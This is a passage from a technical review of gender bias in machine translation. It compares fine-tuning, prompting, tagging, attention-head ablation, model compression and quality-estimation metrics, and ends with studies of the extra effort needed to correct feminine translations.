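2. It examines the sentence structure to find the correct verb form.
3. A controlled language model makes verified word substitutions.
4. A final review checks that the meaning, grammar and structure have not changed.

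The second step matters because some masculine verbs are correct. A woman who says "I completed the project" in Hindi uses the masculine "pura kiya" because it agrees with "project". A program that made every verb feminine would introduce mistakes. The Hindi sentence also loses no information about the speaker's gender, since the English "I" doesn't indicate it either.

Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026) reports accuracy for female speakers of up to 98.88% in Hindi and 100% in Marathi. "Up to" suggests these are the best of several results. The team does not appear to have published a paper on HGAST as of early December 2026, so these figures are hard to compare with those for other methods. They depend heavily on which sentences the test included and how it scored verbs that agree with an object.

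Replacing one verb form with another should disturb a sentence less than adding a word for "woman", so HGAST may well reduce fluency less than PAR does. Its reliance on the voice is a more obvious weakness, because speakers whose gender is detected incorrectly will get the wrong forms. But gender detection is a separate step, so a developer could presumably replace it with a setting that the speaker chooses.

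## Prompting or fine-tuning large language models

A large language model produced the Hindi corrections by following written instructions. A developer who has such a model's weights can also fine-tune it, so there is again a choice between training and inference. *Fine-Tuning vs Prompting Techniques for Gender-Fair Rewriting of Machine Translations* (Mainardi, Garcea and Barrón-Cedeño, 2025) compares the two for making Italian translations gender-neutral. The best fine-tuned model, with 220 million weights, produced the right neutral form for 67% of the words that needed one, compared with 31% for the best prompted model, which has 8 billion weights.

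That doesn't settle the question, because the only models that responded well to prompts were large ones that the researchers never fine-tuned. Other experiments show that a prompt can get a model to use feminine forms with little loss of quality, but its side effects are hard to predict. Training can make a model follow pronouns much more closely, yet the model may still default to masculine forms.

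### Rewriting Italian with a schwa

Some Italian speakers replace gendered endings with a schwa (ə). "Citizens must of course be protected" would normally become "I cittadini devono essere tutelati", with a masculine article, noun and participle. With schwas, it becomes "ə cittadinə devono essere tutelatə". The practice is controversial in Italy and has no agreed grammar, so Mainardi and colleagues wrote their own rules and had linguists check them.

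The model receives the first Italian sentence and has to produce the second, so it works as a rewriter for finished translations.

The researchers took 2,278 Italian translations of English sentences that leave gender open, 1,528 from MT-GenEval and 750 from mGeNTE, a resource for gender-neutral translation. One researcher wrote the schwa version of each translation by hand. The team fine-tuned models on about nine-tenths of these pairs and drew the prompt examples from the same collection. They tested on 841 sentences from Neo-GATE, a benchmark that marks every word needing a neutral ending.

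Neo-GATE uses the same coverage and accuracy metrics as MuST-SHE, except that only the neutral form counts as accurate. It also has a misgeneration score, which rises when a model puts schwas where they don't belong. The table shows the main results, with coverage multiplied by accuracy in the fifth column.

| Model | Method | Coverage | Accuracy | Correct forms per 100 | Misgeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
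| IT5-base (220 million weights) | Fine-tuned | 84.2 | 79.6 | 67.0 | 16.1 |
| BLOOM (560 million) | Fine-tuned | 85.4 | 55.7 | 47.6 | 17.4 |
| mT0-base (580 million) | Fine-tuned | 91.5 | 23.9 | 21.8 | 7.9 |
| Ministral (8 billion) | Prompt with 32 examples | 86.6 | 35.6 | 30.8 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Prompt with 16 examples | 71.6 | 33.0 | 23.6 | 28.3 |
| IT5-base (220 million) | Prompt with 2 examples | 60.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 5.9 |

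Mainardi and colleagues tested three models with prompting and with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised IT5-base from 0.3 to 67.0 correct forms per 100, mT0-base from 0 to 21.8, and BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions, from 0 to 47.2. IT5 is the smallest model and the only one that learned from Italian text alone before fine-tuning, which may explain its lead. When prompted, BLOOMZ still produced 91% of the marked words, but never with a schwa.

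A fine-tuned model can also be sensitive to the format of its input. During training, every input to IT5 began with the Italian for "Rewrite:" and ended with a special marker. Leaving out both at test time lowered its score from 67.0 to 8.7.

### When examples in the prompt help

Few-shot prompting means putting a few solved examples in the prompt before the sentence to process. In the Italian experiment, it worked only for Ministral and Llama 3.1, which had been further trained on conversations. For most of the other models, extra examples left the score at zero or made the output worse. The next table gives correct forms per 100 in a preliminary test on 100 sentences.

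| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8.4 | 22.9 | 28.2 | 31.7 | 31.7 | 30.0 |
| Ministral | 16.7 | 29.5 | 29.1 | 38.8 | 41.0 | 46.3 |

Llama stopped improving at eight examples, while Ministral was still improving at 32. The examples also led Ministral to misplace fewer schwas, cutting its misgeneration score from 94.7 to 30.8. On the full test, however, the same Ministral prompt produced only 30.8 correct forms per 100, down from 46.3. A prompt that scores well on a small sample may do much worse on a larger one, especially if the developer chose it for its score on that sample.

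Few-shot prompting therefore beat fine-tuning only when a conversational model was compared with mT0-base, the weakest fine-tuned model. But the fine-tuned models learned from about 2,000 examples, while a prompt held at most 32. Nobody fine-tuned Ministral on the same data, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the method and how much from the model. Both conversational models also date from 2024 and are small by current standards. A stronger model would probably learn more from the same examples.

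With 32 examples in the prompt, the model has to process 64 extra Italian sentences for each sentence it rewrites, unless the software stores the results of processing the examples. The fine-tuned IT5 processes only the sentence to be rewritten and is about 36 times smaller than Ministral.

Fine-tuned and prompted models made similar mistakes. They often rewrote only part of a phrase, as in "Lə miə amicə tedesca è andatə" ("My German friend went"), where "tedesca" is still feminine. They also changed words that needed no change, such as "atleta" ("athlete"), which is already neutral in the singular but became "atletə" in some outputs.

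### Asking for both genders

Prompting can also produce feminine translations. Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues pointed out in *A Tale of Pronouns* (2023) that research on translation with instruction-tuned models concentrated on standard benchmarks and neglected fairness. In *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024), Sánchez, Andrews and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 for two translations of every English sentence. For "I have friends who are orphans", the Spanish translations should have "amigos huérfanos" for men or a mixed group and "amigas huérfanas" for women. Each prompt contained eight such examples.

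They compared Llama with NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model that takes no such instructions. The table shows average spBLEU against human translations in each gender.

| Output | Masculine reference | Feminine reference |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 40.1 | 28.7 |
| Llama 2, ordinary prompt | 41.6 | 30.9 |
| Llama 2, masculine version | 41.6 | 30.1 |
| Llama 2, feminine version | 31.8 | 39.6 |

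With an ordinary prompt, Llama was nearly as biased toward masculine forms as NLLB. When it produced separate feminine and masculine versions, the feminine ones matched their references almost as well as the masculine ones did. GPT-4o, a newer model, closed the remaining gap, scoring 44.9 for feminine versions and 43.5 for masculine ones over nine languages.

Most sentences in ordinary text offer no choice of gender, so the two versions should be nearly identical. On FLoRes, a general test set, Sánchez and colleagues found that the masculine version scored 41.0, the same as the ordinary prompt, and the feminine version scored 1.4 points lower, a difference they consider minor.

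The side effect is larger in sentences that state a gender. With the ordinary prompt, Llama gave the person the right gender in 67.8% of German cases and 50.0% of Spanish ones. In the feminine version, the figures fell to 52.4% and 34.2%, probably because the request for feminine forms also affected words for men. Asking for two versions therefore makes sense only when the English is ambiguous, which requires a way to detect ambiguity.

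Llama was also less dependable than a dedicated translation system. It sometimes returned only one of the two translations, or none. Sánchez and colleagues left those sentences out of the gender test, so the accuracy figures don't reflect these failures. Some feminine versions were ungrammatical, such as "Tengo amigos que son personas hispanos" ("I have friends who are Hispanic people"), where "amigos" is still masculine and "hispanos" doesn't agree with "personas".

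### Adding the person's gender to the prompt

When the English sentence does reveal a person's gender, the prompt can make it more conspicuous. The idea resembles the 2019 trick of adding "pretty" or "handsome" to the source, but a language model can now work out the gender first. Tran, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Explicit Gender Information Improve Zero-Shot Machine Translation?*, used sentences like "The carpenter built the attendant a desk as a gesture of her love" and proceeded in two steps:

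1. Llama 3.3 reads the sentence after three solved examples. A program then compares how well "male" and "female" would complete the statement "the gender of 'carpenter' is".
2. The program adds the answer to the translation prompt, either as a tag, "carpenter (female)", or as an instruction to use the feminine form for "carpenter".

To compare the two answers in the first step, the program calculates the perplexity of each:

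PPL(g) = exp(−(1/m) × Σᵢ log p(gᵢ | prompt, g₁ … gᵢ₋₁))

Here g is the word "male" or "female", m is its number of tokens, and gᵢ is its i-th token. Lower perplexity means the model assigns the word a higher probability. Choosing the word with the lower perplexity gave the correct gender for 99.3% of people.

Five models then translated the sentences into German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. The tags raised COMET scores in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and language, but by 1.3 points at most. Deliberately wrong tags lowered the score in every combination, by up to 2.8 points. The tag evidently affects the translation even when the pronoun in the sentence contradicts it, so a mistake in the first step can do more harm than leaving the gender out.

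Tran and colleagues did not measure how many people the translations gave the correct gender. Their COMET scores came from COMETKiwi 22, which Zaranis and colleagues found less reliable for women than for men. The experiment is therefore evidence of a small gain in estimated quality, but the gain in feminine forms is unknown. The translation may also include its own version of the "(female)" tag, which a program then has to find and delete.

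### Prompts for inclusive French

General instructions to be fair work less well than a specific label. In *FairTranslate*, Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre (2025) wrote 806 English sentences about 62 occupations, each in a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive version. The inclusive translations use recent French forms such as the pronoun "iel" and the noun "infirmier.ière" (nurse).

Four models translated the sentences with four prompts. The plain prompt only asked for a translation. The moral prompt also described the model as "without gender bias and LGBTQA+ friendly". The linguistic prompt listed inclusive French forms, and the last prompt combined both additions. The table compares the plain and combined prompts by BLEU for each version and by the number of inclusive sentences whose translation contained an inclusive form.

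| Model | Feminine BLEU | Masculine BLEU | Inclusive BLEU | Inclusive forms, out of 806 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 42.3 → 42.1 | 45.4 → 44.7 | 36.7 → 37.1 | 5 → 49 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.9 → 36.4 | 41.4 → 39.3 | 33.8 → 32.2 | 0 → 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7 → 42.8 | 46.2 → 45.2 | 37.5 → 38.3 | 1 → 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.4 → 50.6 | 55.9 → 55.3 | 45.3 → 45.9 | 0 → 86 |

The combined prompt lowered BLEU for feminine and masculine sentences in all four models. It raised BLEU for inclusive sentences in three models and lowered it in the fourth, Mistral. Apart from Mistral's losses, every change was smaller than one point.

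Even the best result, 86 of 806, is under 11%. The test is especially hard because 310 of the English sentences have no pronoun and are identical to the masculine and feminine versions, so nothing in them indicates that the reference is inclusive. But even if all 86 successes were among the other 496 sentences, the success rate on those would be only 17%. The scores are low partly because the models often misinterpret the English. Gemma translated singular "they" as a plural in nearly half of cases, even with the longer prompts.

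Small changes in wording had large and sometimes unwanted effects. Adding only the sentence about being unbiased lowered Llama 3.3's BLEU score by 6.4 points on feminine sentences, 5.5 on masculine ones and 1.4 on the inclusive ones it was supposed to help. When Jourdan and colleagues listed inclusive forms in the prompt, the models tended to use them everywhere, so the researchers added an instruction to use ordinary forms when inclusive ones weren't called for. The final prompt also limited inclusive forms to cases where they were explicitly requested. None of the English sentences contains such a request, so this limit may have suppressed the inclusive forms the prompt was meant to encourage.

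With Mistral and Llama 3.3, the longer prompts also reduced the share of women whose occupation appeared in the feminine. A developer who adds a sentence about inclusion to a prompt should therefore check the feminine forms separately.

### Training a model to use "one"

*Translate With Care*, which covers translation into English from languages with genderless pronouns, found that fine-tuning was much better than prompting at producing gender-neutral translations. For example, the Turkish "Sally ve Adam rakip. O daha hızlı koşuyor" says that Sally and Adam are rivals and that one of them runs faster. GPT-4 and Google Translate translated the pronoun "o" as "he", but the intended translation is "One runs faster".

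The researchers expanded 1,810 training sentences to 5,430 by varying their structure, then fine-tuned mBART-50 on the Turkish, Persian and Indonesian ones. The fine-tuned model chose the right pronoun in 87.6% of 1,914 test sentences, compared with 35.4% for GPT-4 and 22.8% for Google Translate. The test included Estonian and Azerbaijani, which were not in the fine-tuning data. A version fine-tuned only on Indonesian still reached 78.3% across all six test languages.

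Most of the fine-tuned model's lead over GPT-4 came from sentences where only a stereotype suggested a gender. The fine-tuned model used a neutral pronoun in 93.4% of these, compared with 2.5% for GPT-4. When the context did reveal who was meant, GPT-4 was slightly better.

This comparison between fine-tuning and prompting is unfair. The fine-tuned model learned from its training data to use "one", an unusual choice in English, but nothing in particular would have led GPT-4 to use it. A few examples in the prompt might have taught GPT-4 the same convention. The version tested also dates from 2023.

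Fine-tuning also lowered general translation quality, a case of catastrophic forgetting. On OPUS-100, a general test set, BLEU fell from about 15 to 13, and COMET fell in all six languages. Mixing in ordinary sentences, as Naik and colleagues did, might have prevented some of this loss.

### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning, which most current language models go through, also changes how they handle gender. Minimal pair accuracy measures how well a model uses the pronoun, and it requires correct translations of both the "he" and the "she" version of a sentence. Prior bias measures which gender a model favors when the pronoun doesn't indicate one. It is the split between masculine and feminine translations when "they" replaces the original pronoun, excluding translations with no detectable gender.

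In March 2026, Manna and colleagues applied both measures to English–Italian translation with three models of the same size and design: Llama 2, TowerBase and TowerInstruct. TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on text in several languages and on translated sentence pairs. TowerInstruct is TowerBase instruction-tuned for translation.

| Model | Masculine accuracy | Feminine accuracy | Minimal pair accuracy | Masculine share with "they" |
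|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 80.8 | 23.3 | 13.1 | 85.3 |
| TowerBase | 78.4 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 85.6 |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9 | 52.0 | 36.7 | 75.2 |

More translation data made no difference to gender, but instruction tuning more than doubled feminine accuracy and raised the share of feminine translations with "they" to about 25%. Masculine accuracy fell, so part of the change was a shift from masculine to feminine. That shift can't explain the whole change, because the model also got more pairs right, which would not happen if it had only switched its default gender.

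TowerInstruct also improved on jobs that people associate with men. About three-quarters of the pairs that Llama 2 and TowerBase got right involved jobs associated with women, and neither model ever produced the feminine form of "mechanic". For TowerInstruct, the share was almost exactly half.

Training before instruction tuning seems to have helped prepare the model to translate gender correctly. When a model produces a word, each attention head gives the preceding words different weights. In one head, the average weight on "she" during the translation of the profession was 0.11 in Llama 2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Most of the increase was already present in TowerBase, before the translations improved. Instruction tuning may have taught the model to use information it was already attending to, although attention weights alone can't prove this.

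In November 2026, Manna and colleagues extended the comparison to Gemma 2 and two translation models built on it, GemmaX2 and TowerPlus. "Pairs" is minimal pair accuracy, and "Masc." is the masculine share with "they".

| Target language | Gemma 2: Pairs | Gemma 2: Masc. | GemmaX2: Pairs | GemmaX2: Masc. | TowerPlus: Pairs | TowerPlus: Masc. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 10.2 | 85.7 | 43.2 | 78.1 | 64.3 | 89.1 |
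| Spanish | 20.4 | 87.4 | 72.2 | 73.4 | 87.0 | 92.8 |
| French | 10.4 | 83.7 | 55.8 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 90.6 |
| German | 23.9 | 86.1 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 79.9 | 89.4 |

The two translation models, GemmaX2 and TowerPlus, follow pronouns far better than Gemma 2, but GemmaX2 has a weaker masculine default than Gemma 2, while TowerPlus has a stronger one. TowerPlus is the best of the three when a sentence states the gender and the most masculine when it doesn't. Learning to follow a pronoun and becoming less likely to assume a man are evidently separate effects, so training for one doesn't guarantee the other.

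None of these models was instruction-tuned specifically to reduce gender bias. Manna and colleagues do not know which part of the process produced the improvement, so developers don't yet know which steps to copy.

### Switching off attention heads

The November study also looked for the parts of each model that carry gender from the pronoun to the profession. The experiment had four steps:

1. Take sentence pairs that the model already translates correctly.
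2. Rank all its attention heads by how much weight they give to "he" or "she" while the model produces the profession and its article.
3. Switch off the highest-ranked heads, up to 20, by setting their output to zero.
4. Compare the probabilities of the masculine and feminine articles, such as "il" and "la" in Italian, before and after.

The researchers used Italian, French and Spanish. They excluded German because its articles don't reliably identify gender. For example, "der" can be masculine or feminine depending on its role in the sentence. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads, and this changed very little.

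The next table shows how often the preferred article changed from the correct gender to the wrong one. After these changes, switching off more heads made little difference. The ranges cover the three languages.

| Model | Heads switched off | Feminine became masculine | Masculine became feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 4–6 of 1,024 | 74–79% | 4–10% |
| GemmaX2 | 12–17 of 672 | 50–52% | 5–8% |
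| TowerPlus | 7–16 of 672 | 19–28% | about 1% |

With these few heads switched off, TowerInstruct translated about three-quarters of the women as men. An inference-time fix would therefore have to strengthen the signal from these heads, which Manna and colleagues did not try. They suggest targeting the heads in future interventions, for example by adapting only those parts of the model. If that meant changing the heads' weights, it would be training-time mitigation, though it might disturb the rest of the model less than ordinary fine-tuning.

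Strengthening these heads could help only when the sentence contains a pronoun or similar clue, so it would probably not change the masculine default in ambiguous sentences. It may also help less in the best models. TowerPlus kept most of its feminine forms without its highest-ranked heads, which suggests that other parts of the model also carry gender information, and a developer would have to find those too.

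## Gender errors and side effects that BLEU misses

Researchers often report an unchanged BLEU score to show that a gender fix has done no harm. BLEU is reasonable evidence about a translation's general wording, but it doesn't measure gender errors well because so few words carry gender. In Italian, Gaido and colleagues' specialised speech models raised accuracy on words whose gender depends on the speaker from 56% to 87%, while BLEU rose by only 0.28 points.

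BLEU can miss losses just as easily. Making a German system five times faster cut its BLEU score by 9% but cut its correct translations of women in typically male jobs by more than half. Fine-tuning that raised WinoMT accuracy by more than 20 points often gave both people in the sentence the same gender. Newer quality measures are sensitive to gender, but most score masculine translations higher. None of these scores measures the time needed to correct errors, which was about twice as long for feminine translations as for masculine ones.

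### How little BLEU can move

MuST-SHE has about 30,000 words per language. Only 810 of them in Italian and 840 in French depend on the speaker's gender, which is less than 3%. The base Italian model of Gaido and colleagues produced about 455 of the 810 words in either gender. The following rough estimate shows how much BLEU would rise if all 455 changed from the wrong gender to the right one:

1. Suppose 60% of the system's words match the reference, or about 18,000 words. The 455 corrected words add 2.5% to these matches.
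2. Most words also belong to two runs of two words, three runs of three and four runs of four. If the neighbouring words match as often as usual, the matches for these longer runs rise by about 5%, 7.5% and 10%.
3. BLEU is based on the geometric mean of the four shares, so it rises by roughly the average of these increases, about 6%.

For a system with a BLEU score of 27.5, getting all of these words right instead of all of them wrong would raise the score by an estimated 1.7 points. The specialised models got about 153 more words right than the base model, which by the same estimate would add 0.6 points. The observed rise was 0.28 points and was not statistically significant. Fine-tuning on all the men's recordings instead of a balanced selection changed BLEU by more, 0.36 points, with almost no effect on gender accuracy.

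The effect would probably be even smaller on ordinary text, because Bentivogli and colleagues chose only segments with at least one gendered word. They also point out that a rise in BLEU is hard to interpret. BLEU improved when earlier researchers added gender tags, but better gender choices may not have been the reason.

COMET scores on general text can also miss gender errors. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, the multilingual model M2M-100 scored 13 points lower than OPUS-MT on COMET in Spanish, yet its gender accuracy on WinoMT sentences was nearly 3 points higher. The researchers also debiased OPUS-MT by removing gender associations from the encoder's representations of professions, which changed its COMET scores by at most 0.04 points in four languages. But the debiasing had different effects on sentences that state a gender and sentences that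 leave it open, so a developer has to test both kinds.

### Faster systems lose feminine forms

Developers usually speed up a translation model before they release it, and they often use BLEU to check that quality hasn't dropped. In *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*, Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues (2021) tested how speeding up a model affects its translation of gender. They wrote a test set called SimpleGEN, made up of short sentences in which the person's gender is clear, such as "My sister is a physician" or "That physician is a funny lady!" Four commercial systems all used the masculine "médico" when translating the second sentence into Spanish.

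SimpleGEN has 2,664 sentences, half about people in jobs typical of their gender and half about people in jobs typical of the other. A dictionary lists the masculine and feminine translations of each occupation, so a program can check the gender without a reference translation. Renduchintala and colleagues tested four ways of making a model faster:

- **Greedy search** replaces beam search with a beam of five.
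- **Average attention** replaces the decoder's learned weighting of earlier words with a plain average.
- **A shallow decoder** has fewer layers, sometimes with extra layers in the encoder to compensate.
- **8-bit quantisation** stores the weights and does the calculations with less precise numbers.

The experiments covered 56 combinations per language, with results averaged over three training runs. The table shows the German results, and its last four columns give the percentage of correctly gendered occupations.

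| German system | Decoding time (s) | BLEU | Women, typically female jobs | Women, typically male jobs | Men, typically male jobs | Men, typically female jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3,653 | 27.2 | 57.5 | 31.6 | 74.2 | 52.3 |
| Greedy search | 2,505 | 26.7 | 51.5 | 29.7 | 73.5 | 54.0 |
| Average attention | 2,600 | 27.1 | 58.0 | 23.9 | 75.3 | 47.4 |
| Shallow decoder, larger encoder | 1,961 | 27.1 | 57.7 | 26.5 | 73.8 | 46.7 |
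| 8-bit quantisation | 2,205 | 26.1 | 50.5 | 24.6 | 71.3 | 46.8 |
| Fastest combination | 733 | 24.7 | 46.3 | 14.8 | 70.3 | 36.7 |

Average attention lowered BLEU by only 0.1 points, but the model lost a quarter of its correct translations of women in typically male jobs. In the fastest combination, accuracy fell from 31.6% to 14.8% for these women, but by only 3.9 points for men in the same jobs. The sentences for both groups use the same occupations, so lost vocabulary can't explain most of the drop.

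Spanish shows the same pattern, but milder. The fastest combination lowered BLEU from 33.2 to 31.1 and accuracy for women in typically male jobs from 41.7% to 29.5%. Greedy search was the least harmful technique overall, and in Spanish it even raised accuracy for these women by about a point. In German, though, it lowered accuracy for women in typically female jobs by 6 points.

Compression has a similar effect on much larger models. In *What Do Compressed Multilingual Machine Translation Models Forget?*, Mohammadshahi, Nikoulina and colleagues (2022) quantised the 12-billion-weight version of M2M-100 to 8 bits. This cut its memory use by three-quarters and lowered average spBLEU over 3,763 language directions by 0.6%, from 22.44 to 22.31. Removing 30% of the weights instead lowered the score by 6.6%. On the gender benchmark, compression amplified bias even in languages with plenty of training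 data.

Neither study started from a debiased model, so it is unknown how much of a gender fix would survive these optimisations. A developer who fine-tunes a model and then compresses it should measure gender accuracy again afterwards, even if BLEU has barely changed. Greedy search also conflicts with reranking, because it produces only one translation to choose from.

### When the tag spreads to a second person

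WinoMT checks the gender of only one of the two people in each sentence, so a high score can hide problems with the other person's gender. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", "she" refers to the developer, but a system that makes both people feminine gets full marks.

*Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It* (Saunders, Sallis and Byrne, 2020) added a measure called L2, the percentage of sentences in which the second person mentioned, to whom the pronoun does not refer, also receives the pronoun's gender. A system that makes every second person masculine would score about 50%, because half the pronouns are masculine, so the paper looked mainly at the change from the baseline, ΔL2. A large increase means that a gender signal for one person has also influenced the other.

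They compared five small training sets. The first was the set of hand-written sentences from Saunders and Byrne that leaves out WinoMT's professions, and the other four added gender tags. For those four, the test sentences also had the correct gender tag after the word for the person in question. The fine-tuned models were used only to choose between gendered variants of the baseline's translations, so BLEU stayed within 0.3 points of the baseline in every case. ΔL2 is in percentage points.

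| Training sentences | German accuracy | German ΔL2 | Spanish accuracy | Spanish ΔL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 60.1 | – | 49.6 | – |
| "the trainer finished her work" | 82.3 | 27.4 | 66.3 | 29.7 |
| "the trainer (F) finished her work" | 81.7 | 26.6 | 69.0 | 26.4 |
| "the trainer (F) finished the work" | 84.1 | 24.2 | 70.9 | 13.2 |
| "the trainer (F) and the choreographer (M) finished the work" | 77.4 | 1.1 | 80.6 | 0.3 |
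| "the trainer (F), the choreographer (M)" | 80.6 | 2.0 | 83.1 | 8.7 |

With the original sentences, accuracy for the first person rose by 22.2 points in German, but the models also gave the second person the pronoun's gender 27.4 points more often. They had learned to apply one gender to everyone, much like the French models of Naik and colleagues. Adding a tag directly after the correct noun hardly helped when each training sentence mentioned only one person.

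Training on sentences about two people with different gender tags nearly eliminated changes to the wrong person's gender. In Spanish, it also raised accuracy to more than 80%, compared with at most 70.9% for the single-person sets. In German, accuracy was 6.7 points lower than with the best single-person set, so a developer who looked only at BLEU and WinoMT accuracy would have chosen a model that often changes the wrong person's gender.

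Translating "designer" as feminine is not a mistake in any one sentence, since the English doesn't give the designer's gender, but a pattern of such translations is harmful. If a user asks for a feminine doctor and the system also makes every patient, colleague and boss in the sentence a woman, it has replaced one unfounded assumption with another.

Training on the two-person sets also made the models rely on the tags. When the test sentences had no tags, accuracy was between 47.9% and 60.5%, about the same as the baseline or slightly lower. A coreference model can add the tags automatically. Its tags matched the human ones in 84% of sentences and gave accuracy between 77.7% and 80.6%, but they spread somewhat more, with ΔL2 between 3.7 and 12.6.

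Neutral forms spread in the same way. Saunders and colleagues trained models with placeholders for new neutral endings and tested them on sentences with "they". In German, training on tagged single-person sentences with a pronoun produced the neutral form for 27.3% of the people who needed it, but the second person in the sentence also became neutral 28.2 points more often. The list of tagged professions worked much better in Spanish, with 56.5% accuracy and a ΔL2 of 0.7.

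Large language models still make gender errors in translation. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, specified each person's gender in the prompt. This gave the best results of any method at the time, but they found what they call gender interference when they controlled several people's genders at once.

### Quality estimation has a masculine bias

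Quality estimation models judge a translation against its source sentence, so they might be better suited than BLEU to detecting gender errors. Zaranis and colleagues tested 11 of them (seven trained scorers and four language models prompted to give scores) on pairs of human translations that differ only in gender.

When the English left the gender open, most measures scored the masculine version significantly higher in eight target languages. The bias grew with model size in the COMETKiwi family. Nearly all the measures also scored gender-neutral translations below gendered ones, even though the gendered ones added information that was not in the English.

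A measure can also look fair because its scores don't reflect gender. Mistral 7B's scores showed little preference for men, but when the preceding sentence revealed the gender, it gave translations with the right and wrong gender the same score 85% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. Language models tend to give round scores such as 85, 90 or 95, which are too coarse to reflect a difference of one or two word endings.

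Adding context can reduce a metric's overall errors and still widen the gap between its errors on women and men. Zaranis and colleagues put the preceding English sentence before the source. They also put either that same sentence or a machine translation of it before the translation being scored. With the translated context, COMETKiwi 22's error rate fell from 28% to 19%. But its errors on women rose from 0.84 to 6.68 times its errors on men, because the improvement came mainly from sentences about men. The added machine translation may itself have favoured masculine forms.

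Results on human translations may also be too optimistic. COMETKiwi 23 XXL made slightly fewer errors on women than on men when scoring human translations, with a women-to-men error ratio of 0.87, but the ratio was 1.62 on Google Translate output with the correct gender.

A reranker keeps only the highest-scoring candidate, so it can turn a small difference in scores into a strong preference. Suppose a debiased model produces equal numbers of masculine and feminine candidates that are otherwise identical. If the masculine ones score 0.850 and the feminine ones 0.836, which is about COMETKiwi 22's average gap in Spanish, the reranker picks a masculine one every time. Real candidates also differ in wording, so a feminine one can still win, but only if the rest of the sentence is good enough to make up the difference. Reranking could therefore undo a debiasing method while raising the COMETKiwi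 score.

The bias can also enter training data, because developers often use quality scores to discard poor sentence pairs from web text. For gender-ambiguous English sentences with Italian translations, a COMETKiwi 23 XXL threshold of 0.8 kept 75% of the masculine versions but only 63% of the feminine ones. Human translators had written both versions, so the filter removed more feminine translations for reasons unrelated to quality.

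FairQE, a 2026 system that combines an ordinary quality score with a language model's judgement, corrects part of this bias. Jang and colleagues tested it on sentences that state a gender, counting how often it scored the correct version higher. With COMETKiwi 22 as the ordinary scorer, accuracy rose from 95.0% to 97.3% in Arabic, from 99.2% to 99.7% in German, and from 55.3%, just above the 50% expected by chance, to 74.0% in Hindi.

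FairQE also improved general quality scoring, raising the average correlation with human ratings from 0.743 to 0.812 on a standard English–German benchmark. A language model that judged translations without FairQE's correction did slightly better, at 0.830, but had a stronger masculine bias. FairQE helped less with neutral translations, which still scored below gendered ones in German, Spanish and Italian.

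The language model's judgement is also biased. Used alone, it gave feminine translations 98.3% of the masculine score on average over six languages, slightly worse than COMETKiwi 22's 98.5%. Combining the two raised this to 99.4%. FairQE must also first detect which words involve gender, and a mistake there affects every later step. The fairness tests contain only sentences with gendered words, so they don't measure how often FairQE would intervene wrongly in ordinary text.

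### The time and money that corrections take

Human readers noticed the loss of fluency when a reranker added words to Hindi translations. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) studied how gender errors affect the users of a translation by having 88 participants correct Google Translate's translations into Italian, Spanish and German. Most were professional translators, and 14 were Italian high-school students.

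Each set contained 250 sentences. One participant had to make each translation feminine and another had to make the same translation masculine, so any difference in effort came from gender, not the difficulty of the sentence. Participants also corrected other serious errors. The table gives the total editing time per set in hours and minutes and the number of edits per 100 words.

| Set | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Edits, feminine | Edits, masculine |
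|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender stated in the English | 2:58 | 2:11 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Italian, first-person speech | 2:33 | 1:27 | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| Italian, ambiguous biographies | 2:38 | 0:57 | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| Spanish, ambiguous biographies | 2:13 | 1:13 | 14.9 | 5.8 |
| German, ambiguous biographies | 2:12 | 0:30 | 15.6 | 5.5 |
| Italian, ambiguous biographies, students | 2:08 | 0:29 | 13.2 | 1.8 |

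Participants took an average of 2 hours 27 minutes to produce the feminine versions and 1 hour 8 minutes to produce the masculine ones. They changed 221 of the 250 sentences to make them feminine and 64 to make them masculine. The time gap was smallest when the English stated the gender, but the feminine versions still took 36% longer. The gap was especially wide for students because they corrected little besides gender.

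The real difference in working time is probably smaller. Sentences that needed no changes counted as taking no time, although someone still had to read them, and most of these were masculine. Every sentence also contained at least one gendered word, as in a biography or a CV, so the difference would be smaller in most other texts.

Automatic scores did not predict this effort well. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues compared the gaps in time and edits with the gap between BLEU scores against masculine and feminine references. They found only weak correlations, and COMET did no better than BLEU. A method that narrows the BLEU gap may therefore save users more or less work than the score suggests, and only a test with people who correct the output would show which.

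The researchers also estimated the price of professional correction for an average Italian set of 5,629 words. Some agencies charge by the amount of editing. At a full translation rate of €0.09 per word, they might charge 35% of the rate for up to 10 edits per 100 words and 40% for 10 to 20. Correcting the feminine version would then cost €202.63, 14% more than the €177.30 for the masculine one.

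That figure depends heavily on the price bands. The feminine versions averaged 10.9 edits per 100 words, just over the limit. If the agency had priced each set separately, only the ambiguous biographies would have cost more. Editing time is a better guide to the work, and it was 78% longer for the feminine versions across the three professional Italian sets. Under a flat rate per word, both versions would cost €177.30, and the translator would not be paid for the extra work.
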